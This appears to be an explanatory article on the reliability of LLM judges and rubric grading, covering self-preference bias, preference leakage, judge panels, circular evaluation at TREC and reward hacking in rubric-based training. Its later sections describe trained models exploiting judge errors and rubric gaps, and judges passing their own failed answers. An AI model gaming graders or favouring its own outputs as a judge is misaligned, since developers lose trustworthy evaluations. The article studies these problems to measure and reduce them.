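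Comparing raw scores would have hidden Terra's preference for its own answers, because Terra generally scores lower than the other judges. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, but it marked its competitors' answers down by even more.

Without expert grades for comparison, Sol would look biased if it correctly gave its own answers higher scores for a real strength that other judges missed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments of their quality. A program that can check whether an answer meets each requirement provides an even firmer standard.

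### Counting wrong passes

Pombal and colleagues take that approach in the revised version of their April 2026 paper. They look only at criteria that an answer really fails, and count how often the judge passes them anyway:

ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes) ÷ (share of unrelated models' failed criteria that the judge passes)

Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 criteria and it wrongly passes 15 of them, or 30%. If it wrongly passes 20% of the criteria that unrelated models' answers fail, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes 60% of failed criteria, whichever model wrote the answer, is far too lenient, but its ratio is 1. Writing good answers doesn't directly raise a judge's ratio, because the rates include only failed criteria.

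The study's twelve models came from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude). The correct verdicts are known for two of its benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in lower case. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its criteria are the tests that each program should pass. No judge wrote any of the criteria, so the results measure only the effect of overlap between judge and candidate.

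On IFEval, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and most were below 1.2. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but its answers failed only 32 criteria, seven of which it wrongly passed as judge. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which is too wide to conclude much about GPT-5.

The ratios on LiveCodeBench varied much more. GPT-5's was 20.15, although it judged about 97% of the tests correctly. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how many percentage points the bias added to each judge's own score. This is the number of wrong passes the judge gave itself, minus the number expected at its rate for unrelated models, as a percentage of the roughly 5,800 tests per model.

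| Judge | Its own failed tests | Wrongly passed, own | Wrongly passed, unrelated | Ratio | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 38% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 853 | 30% | 17% | 1.78 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,095 | 78% | 58% | 1.34 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 953 | 6% | 8% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

GPT-5's ratio is high mainly because it hardly ever passed an unrelated model's failures. It wrongly passed 128 of its own failed tests, a small number out of 5,800. Maverick's ratio is lower, but the bias added over three times as much to its score, because Maverick failed many more tests and missed most of those failures. A developer checking whether a ranking is safe should therefore look at the change in scores as well as the ratio.

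GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot, because a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues found that better models' failed programs were harder for the judges as a group, so they compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120b and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Difficulty therefore explains part of the original figure, but a large gap remains.

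The margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the tests were independent. Each program has about 33 tests, and one misunderstanding can make many of them fail together. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the program and again when judging it, it could wrongly pass many tests at once. That would count as self-preference under this ratio, even though GPT-5 would be repeating a mistake rather than rewarding its own style.

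### Self-preference on medical criteria

HealthBench's criteria have no program to check them, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of a panel with one judge from each of the five families as the reference. Against this reference, five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were stricter with their own answers. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.54.

The effect on scores was sometimes large. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6, even after scores were corrected for each judge's general leniency. Four Llama and Qwen judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B's answers, by 3 to 5 points, so part of the 10.9 seems to come from a weakness that small judges share. GPT-5's bias matters more in practice because 4.6 points could easily change the order of the leading models.

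The panel is an imperfect reference. Its members scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on HealthBench's own test of agreement with physicians, where 1 is perfect. A judge that correctly disagreed with the panel would seem to be overrating the answer. The panel also included GPT-5, whose votes could help make its own mistakes part of the reference. When Pombal and colleagues left each judge's model family out of the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The original figures were too low for these two models, though the new panels could still share errors with the judges.

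Self-preference was strongest on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health. Judging its own answer raised a judge's odds of a wrong pass about 2.2 times as much on emergency referral criteria as on criteria with no assigned theme. The estimate for communication was 6.5 times, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. Self-preference was also slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe something good. When a criterion describes a fault, a judge overrates an answer by failing to notice the fault.

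Splitting the judgment into yes-or-no criteria seems to reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found significantly less of it with this method than when they asked the judge which of two answers was better. The evidence on overall scoring is less clear. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having judges assess several dimensions of an answer in a structured way. But when Ansari and colleagues took the five scoring criteria away from their judges, the bias hardly changed, at 1.26 places compared with 1.22. Those criteria were broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the judges could rank the answers differently from their own scores. Specific criteria would give judges less discretion.

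### When the candidate learned from the judge

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where one model writes a candidate's training data and the same model, or a related one, later judges the candidate. Developers often use the strongest available model for both jobs.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The resulting "students" answered questions from two benchmarks, and the teachers judged them in pairs. For two teachers, 1 and 2, the leakage score is

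score = ½ × [(w₁ − a₁)/a₁ + (w₂ − a₂)/a₂]

where w₁ is the win rate that teacher 1 gives its own student, and a₁ is the average of the win rates that the two teachers give that student. Suppose each teacher says that its own student wins 62% of the time and the other student wins 38%. Both averages are 50%, so the score is 12/50, or 24%.

The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, almost the same as in this example. It was 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Using the same model as teacher and judge therefore doesn't always produce a bias on this measure. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. Each would then rate the other's student about as highly as its own, and the score would not reveal a bias.

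Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

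The second row is the most worrying for anyone choosing an independent judge. The bias weakened only slightly when the judge's answers were used to train one model and that model's answers were used to train the candidate. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for an outsider to trace such a chain.

The bias seems to depend on style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student wrote each answer with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style but keep their meaning, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Ansari and colleagues also found that judges can be biased without being told which model wrote each answer, and that telling them slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places.

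Leakage also depended on how the students were trained. It fell to 5.2% when they learned from the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers instead of copying the teachers' answers. Learning from preferences is closer to training on a judge's rubric scores, though the experiment didn't include rubrics. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so specific yes-or-no criteria may limit it, but this would need testing.

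### How much of it is uncertainty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the reported self-preference reflects judges' difficulty with the questions rather than a bias towards their own answers. Researchers commonly take questions that a judge answered wrongly and count how often it prefers its own wrong answer to a right one. But a judge that couldn't answer a question often can't tell which answer is right, so it may pick its own by guessing.

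As a control, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and keep the right answer as the opponent. If the judge prefers the other model's wrong answer as often as it preferred its own, the preference doesn't come from having written the answer. The difference between the two rates is the remaining self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows how much the results varied. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

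| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Llama 3.1 8B looked biased before the control and almost perfectly neutral after it. GPT-4 preferred other models' worse summaries to its own. Overall, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, and half the experiments no longer show statistically significant bias.

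The 10.4% figure averages the percentage reductions across experiments, including reductions of more than 100%, where a judge preferred the other models' wrong answers. Those cases partly cancel the ones where a bias remains, so the figure is easy to misread. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, about a third of the original effect remained. The larger Qwen models kept a clear bias on several tasks, and so did some models on following instructions, translation and truthfulness. The bigger, more capable judges were the most likely to keep a bias, and developers are also most likely to use them.

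The control has weaknesses. Another model's wrong answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's, which would make the judge look biased towards its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only wrong answers that matched the judge's, and the results were consistent. On open-ended tasks, however, other models decided which answer was worse, so the "wrong" answers may not always have been wrong. The models are now old, and the judges compared whole answers without a rubric.

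The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, matching for difficulty removed much of the apparent bias, and a substantial bias remained for some strong models. They differ mostly on what to call the part that disappears. If a judge passes a bad answer, the leaderboard score is too high whether the judge favoured the answer or couldn't tell it was wrong, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. Rewriting answers to disguise their style could reduce favouritism, but a judge that can't solve the problem needs better information or needs to be replaced.

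### Using other judges

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. A different model from the same developer may not be enough. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed answers from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. When many models are compared, a judge is unrelated to all of them only if its developer has no model in the comparison.

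Using a judge from another model family still leaves the mistakes that models from different companies share. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the judges made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

A panel of judges can reduce the effect of self-preference because no single judge decides the verdict. Suppose an answer fails a criterion, and four of the five judges on a panel would each wrongly pass it 20% of the time. The fifth judge wrote the answer and would pass it 60% of the time. If all five judge independently, a majority will pass the answer 12% of the time, compared with 6% if the fifth judge were as strict as the others. The bias adds 6 percentage points to the panel's error rate, whereas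 it would add 40 if the fifth judge graded alone.

Real panels do worse than this because their errors aren't independent. Pombal and colleagues' five-family panel wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests 4.2 times as often as those of unrelated models, compared with 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. The panel needed three votes to pass a test and GPT-5 had only one, so at least two judges from other families must have agreed with each of these mistakes. Self-preference can't explain their votes, so either GPT-5's failures were hard for any judge to spot, or the other judges made the same error as GPT-5.

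In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a large panel adds. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones by the formula used earlier for overlapping criteria. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

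The best single judge scored 71.8% on the same items, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These results are discouraging, but the comparison is a little unfair to panels because Kohli needed human labels to identify the best judge. Without labels, a panel protects a developer from picking a bad judge. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

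A more varied panel might be better than a bigger one. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models and small open models made rather different mistakes. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and three leading models alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate tested, at 71.3%. Adding small judges makes a panel more independent but also adds errors, so a developer would need some trusted examples to find out whether it is worthwhile.

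Trusted examples can also correct a single judge. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had judged. One answer in each pair came from a student model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student than it wrongly favoured the other model. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced this gap from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the judge's instructions did not help, and asking it to reason first helped only slightly.

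Another option is to drop the criteria on which judges disagree. Pombal and colleagues found that this can reduce self-preference, perhaps because vague criteria make it easier for a judge to favour its own answers. But it can also remove the most important criteria. Doctors often disagree about whether a reply makes an emergency threshold clear enough, and emergency referrals are among the topics where self-preference is strongest. Deleting those criteria would make the scores look more reliable while removing a safety check. It would be better to rewrite them or have a person decide the disputed cases.

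Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Removing the criteria that judges disagree on therefore leaves in every criterion they all get wrong.

### Turning criteria into code

Developers can avoid a model judge if a program can check the criteria. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate criteria into short Python programs. A model writes each program once, and the program can then score any number of answers. It gives the same answer the same score every time, whoever wrote the answer. The fastest version was 192 times as fast as a model judge.

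The researchers tested the programs on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. They tried nine versions, varying which of three models wrote the code and which text-processing tools the model was given. ArgQuality contains written arguments, and HelpSteer contains general requests.

| Grading method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the nine sets of programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
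| Small model judging each criterion | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly, no rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The comparison overstates how well the programs do on arguments, because the table gives the best of nine attempts on each benchmark and ArgQuality has only 94 pairs. The model judge also did badly on ArgQuality partly because it gave yes-or-no verdicts on broad qualities such as clarity, which produced many ties. An even smaller model that scored the same qualities from 1 to 10 reached 90%.

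On HealthBench, 53% is hardly better than guessing. The bad answers in this test were written for a different question, as in the RubricRAG experiments, so they should have been fairly easy to spot. The criteria were again broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, which are hard to express as rules. A program for one of the physicians' specific criteria might do better, but Dhole and colleagues did not test that.

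The code shows why the results are so uneven. GPT-5.5's program for judging arguments contains lists of words and phrases that suggest good reasoning or evidence, such as "therefore", "studies" and "according to". People who argue well probably use these words more often. But the phrase "according to" doesn't show whether the source exists, and a model trained on such a score could learn to add the phrases without improving the argument. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

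Code works best for checking mechanical criteria, such as whether a reply is in lower case or a program passes a test. Running the tests on GPT-5's programs would have prevented all 128 of its wrong passes. Developers could therefore check these criteria with code and keep the model judge for the rest.

Even a grading program without bugs checks only what its author thought of. Dhole and colleagues give the example of a patient who mentions a penicillin allergy. A program could detect the allergy, reward other antibiotics and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin, which is a form of penicillin. If the rubric author overlooked the allergy, the program would lack these rules, and an answer recommending amoxicillin could get full marks even though the grader has no self-preference.

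## When the answering system uses the grader's own criteria

A grader with no self-preference can still give misleading scores if developers used the same grader, or a very similar one, to build the system it grades. This can easily happen without anyone trying to cheat. Test organisers publish their grading prompts so that others can check the results, and a prompt for identifying useful text is also a good component for a search engine.

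### How the overlap arises

*UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source tool of the same name, in which GPT-4o grades how relevant a passage is to a query, from 0 to 3. The tool reproduces a method that Microsoft uses for Bing. The June 2024 paper announced that a TREC track would use the tool that year, so any team could have used it to grade and reorder its own results before submitting them. Conversely, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests whether models built to rank search results can serve as judges.

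Some report-writing systems plan a report by listing the facts it should contain, which is also how a grader produces nuggets. GINGER, for example, is a report-writing system, but Li and colleagues used its planning step to produce one set of nuggets for grading other systems in the DoGMaTiQ tests. A developer can also build a grader's standards into a model by training it on rubric scores, even if the finished system contains no grading prompt.

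In their catalogue of evaluation problems, Dietz and colleagues add that a system and its grader can overlap through shared training data or similar design choices. A developer may therefore be unaware of the overlap.

### The dispute over TREC 2024

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, argued that UMBRELA could replace human judges for ranking systems in tests like TREC. In the 2024 track, 19 teams submitted 77 sets of ranked passages for 301 queries. UMBRELA graded passages for every query, but NIST's assessors judged only 27 queries entirely by hand, with an average of 332 passages each. Each set's score was its NDCG, which rewards putting relevant passages near the top. On those 27 queries, the rankings of the sets based on UMBRELA's grades and on the assessors' grades had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, so they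 put nearly 95% of pairs in the same order.

UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower, while only 263 passages got the top grade from both. It still ranked most of the systems correctly.

Upadhyay and colleagues also concluded that having people correct UMBRELA's grades brought no obvious benefit, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared UMBRELA with the fully manual judgments on the same 27 queries, whereas they had to compare the human-assisted judgments with the manual ones across different queries. The assisted methods did about as well as UMBRELA despite this disadvantage, so they may be better.

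The study also had just 27 queries, and tau averaged only 0.77 over random samples of nine. It had no second group of assessors, so it is unclear how closely two human rankings would have agreed.

Clarke and Dietz disputed the main conclusion using the same track. Clarke's team had submitted an entry that ordered passages by GPT-4o's judgments in order to exploit automatic grading. It ranked 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the assessors'. The entry used a published prompt that was different from UMBRELA's, so a developer can get an inflated score without the grader's exact wording.

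A second entry from the same team used a relevance-grading prompt to reorder the passages in the organisers' baseline, and this really did improve the results. The baseline rose from 9th to 4th place under human judgment, and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team added UMBRELA as a final ranking step. They sorted each entry's passages by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new order twice, once with those same grades and once with the assessors'. A small example shows why the first score is bound to be high. In its simplest form, NDCG is

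NDCG = Σ (gradeᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1)) ÷ (the highest total that any order could give)

where i is a passage's position. Suppose UMBRELA grades three passages 3, 2 and 1, and a person grades the same passages 1, 3 and 2. Sorting them by UMBRELA's grades gives a perfect NDCG of 1 on those grades, whatever the passages contain. On the person's grades, the same order scores 3.89/4.76, or 0.82.

In the simulation, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the assessors'. Reordering did consistently improve the systems under human judgment, but on UMBRELA's scores the twelve wrongly appeared to have almost no room left to improve. The simulation is an extreme case because the same grades were used for both reordering and scoring. A developer who ran UMBRELA separately would get slightly different grades and probably a slightly lower score.

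The rankings also agreed less after the reordering:

| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the best systems, agreement was already poor before the simulation, and reordering lowered it by only 0.07. This poor initial agreement is a problem for automatic grading even without circularity, because researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz also report a tau of −0.40 among the top five, but five systems make only ten pairs. UMBRELA put seven of those pairs in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least that badly about a quarter of the time.

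The systems also became more alike once they all sorted their passages by the same grades. A second group of human assessors might struggle to use 27 queries to rank twelve systems whose scores were within 0.04 of each other. The gap between 0.95 and 0.70 is therefore better evidence of inflation than the fall in tau.

The two sides have since moved closer. Nick Craswell of Microsoft, who worked on the study with Upadhyay, also worked with Clarke and Dietz on the catalogue of evaluation problems. There they accept UMBRELA's results for systems that don't contain such a grader, and advise against using a grader that the systems may contain. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025), whose team included Craswell and Clarke, also lists circular evaluation among the open problems. On this reading, the 0.89 is a fair result for the systems that teams entered in 2024, few of which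 included a grader, but weak evidence about later systems, which are more likely to include one.

### Reports built around the grader's nuggets

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in systems that write reports in *Insider Knowledge*. Their system, Crucible, writes its own nuggets for a request, finds sentences in the documents that answer them, and assembles those sentences into a report with citations. To see what happens when such a system knows or guesses the grader's nuggets, they needed nuggets written without a language model's help, which they found for 19 report requests in TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track. Assessors had read documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi and written 10 to 20 questions with answers for most requests.

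Crucible often covered the human nuggets without access to them. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it generated a question about how many cases the manufacturer, Bayer, had lost. The sentence it wrote in response also mentioned the claim that an ingredient causes cancer, which answered the assessors' question about what the lawsuits allege. Another of its questions matched the assessors' question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one of the plaintiffs.

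Dietz and colleagues then gave Crucible information that a system being graded would not normally have. The grader was Auto-ARGUE running on Llama 3.3 70B, the same model Crucible used. The grading prompts let Crucible discard sentences that the grader would probably reject. The table shows the relative changes in score, which varied with the length of the report.

| What Crucible was given | Measure | Change in score |
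|---|---|---|
| Prompt for checking citations | Citations that support their sentence | +18% to +20% |
| Prompt for checking nuggets | Nuggets covered per sentence | +11% to +140% |
| Prompt for checking nuggets | Sentences that contain a nugget | +3% to +7% |
| The human-written nuggets | Share of nuggets covered | +44% to +59% |

With both the prompts and the nuggets, Crucible could score 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures. The nuggets helped more than the prompts in covering what the assessors wanted. Discarding sentences made the reports more concise but usually lowered the share of nuggets covered, since it can't add information.

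These near-perfect scores aren't evidence that Crucible writes near-perfect reports. Suppose the nuggets make up half of what a good report should contain, and a report covers 98% of them but only 40% of the rest. By the earlier formula for incomplete rubrics, its true coverage is 69%, so the score is 29 points too high. The report may still be better than one written without the nuggets, because it covers more of what the assessors considered important. But the test no longer measures whether the system can identify what is important without being given the nuggets.

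Dietz and colleagues have little human evidence on how much of the gain is real. For one request, they compared a report from the basic system with one from the version that had the prompts and nuggets. They disagreed about which report contained more relevant facts, although one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy.

Early results from TREC 2025 also suggest that automatic scores can hide differences between systems. In a track that used Auto-ARGUE, checking citations with the grader's own prompt raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different versions of the system all then scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, scores for different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

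### Training on generated rubrics

A model trained on rubric scores can gradually pick up the grader's flaws. Early in training, most changes that raise the score also improve the answers. As the easy improvements run out, the model increasingly learns whatever the rubric or judge rewards by mistake. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why mistakes about which answers are best do the most damage. In the standard theory, training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 55 times as large for an answer that scores 0.9 as for one that scores 0.5. A bad answer that wrongly scores 0.9 will therefore become much more common, while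 errors in ranking low-scoring answers hardly matter. In the paper's calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly could still lead to nearly optimal results.

To make rubrics better at separating strong answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them from the question alone, then refine them by finding what distinguished pairs of strong answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 medical questions. It scored 30.0% on HealthBench when trained with the unrefined rubrics and 35.1% when trained with rubrics refined on four varied pairs.

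When training ran longer, performance with the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, both on HealthBench and in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. The same happened on financial questions. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Among strong answers, rubrics refined on varied pairs identified the one GPT-4.1 preferred only 48% of the time, up from 40%, with ties counted as wrong.

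GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, so that the decline could not be explained by different preferences between the rubric writer and the judge. But the comparisons can't reveal flaws that GPT-4.1 overlooks. The decline on HealthBench is more independent evidence, because physicians wrote its criteria.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics from RubricHub, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as judge. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

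With GPT-4o mini as judge, the share of new passes that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, so most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, the share of rejected passes stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising. Across all runs, about a third of the wrong passes were for criteria that required two things when the answer had only one. Splitting such criteria would be an easy improvement.

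A better judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. The same three models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time with the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. The exact figures are uncertain because models made all of these judgments and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once.

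*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using physicians' criteria. Its medical models also trained on RubricHub's rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the models on HealthBench criteria written for single conversations and on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which recur across many conversations. The consensus criteria test, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

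| Qwen3 4B | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on one score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Trained on groups of criteria, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |

Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and neither set was the training rubric, although the paper treats the first column as the score that training optimises and the second as independent. The reversal is therefore more than a gap between generated and expert criteria. A developer could test the trained model on thousands of independent expert criteria, see an improvement, and miss the damage.

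Training likely teaches the model to exploit the weighted sum by collecting easy points instead of the main one. When given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, but changing how the judge combined the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's method, ProRubric, rewrites each group of criteria as one requirement and adds a condition under which an answer fails it. This method scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria, still far below the untrained model. Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers brought the score to 66.3, higher than any of the reinforcement learning methods, though the model then did worse on medical and science exams.

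The damage also depends on the subject. When judges from two model families compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine and the trained model's in writing and dialogue, but they disagreed in science. Rubrics may work better for writing because a good story can't be assembled from unrelated additions, although the paper doesn't establish the reason.

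These results make some of the earlier successes less certain. Gunjal, Jayalath, Tkachenko and their colleagues all reported gains on HealthBench, where most criteria are specific to one conversation. Their models may have improved in every way, but their total scores could also have risen while their scores on the consensus criteria fell. Reporting scores for the two sets of criteria separately would be an easy way to check.

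### Keeping the test separate

The most obvious remedy is to hide the grading criteria from developers. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that let developers run experiments without seeing the prompts or nuggets, and TREC's Auto-Judge track already uses one called TIRA. Hiding the nuggets is probably more important than hiding the prompts, because Clarke's team exploited automatic grading with a different prompt from the grader's, whereas Crucible's coverage rose sharply once it had the nuggets.

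Keeping the criteria secret prevents people from disputing them. Organisers could publish the criteria after each test and write new ones for the next, but that would be expensive. Hidden criteria are also less useful if a model can guess them. In their catalogue, Dietz and colleagues recommend criteria that depend on real understanding of the user's situation, though these are also the hardest for models and people to write.

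Developers should also use separate rubrics for training and testing. The HealthBench results suggest that different wording isn't enough if both rubrics mostly reward including more information. A useful test would include criteria for correctness, relevance and whether the answer buries its main point, and some comparisons made without a rubric. Using several judges from different companies is not a substitute, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had three such judges and still preferred the trained model's answers whenever it used the rubric.

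A second judge is more useful for deciding when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If one judge always gives higher scores, the gap between them should stay about the same, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores specifically. To counter this, the paper leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

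Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning the rubric's requirements. With the weak judge, it peaked at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising. However, this measure can't detect requirements that are missing from the rubric.

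None of these checks replaces testing with people. Canva, a design company, first tests changes to its search engine on artificial data and then runs experiments with real users. The automatic test can have some flaws as long as it usually agrees with the later experiments on whether a change improves search.

Another option is to reserve one model family for grading, and DoGMaTiQ's results offer some evidence for this. The ten systems that used Crucible formed a separate cluster with inflated scores when Llama, the model they ran on, also wrote the nuggets. No such cluster appeared when Claude wrote the nuggets, even though Llama still edited them. Changing only the model that drafted the nuggets therefore seems to have removed most of the inflation.

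But Llama's nuggets were also less tailored to the user than Claude's, so they may have been worse for other reasons. If Llama's nuggets had badly misplaced ten systems, it is also surprising that the two sets tied when people judged the reports. Li and colleagues expect that Claude's nuggets would inflate the scores of a version of Crucible running on Claude in the same way. Running Crucible on both models and grading each version with both sets of nuggets would test this directly.
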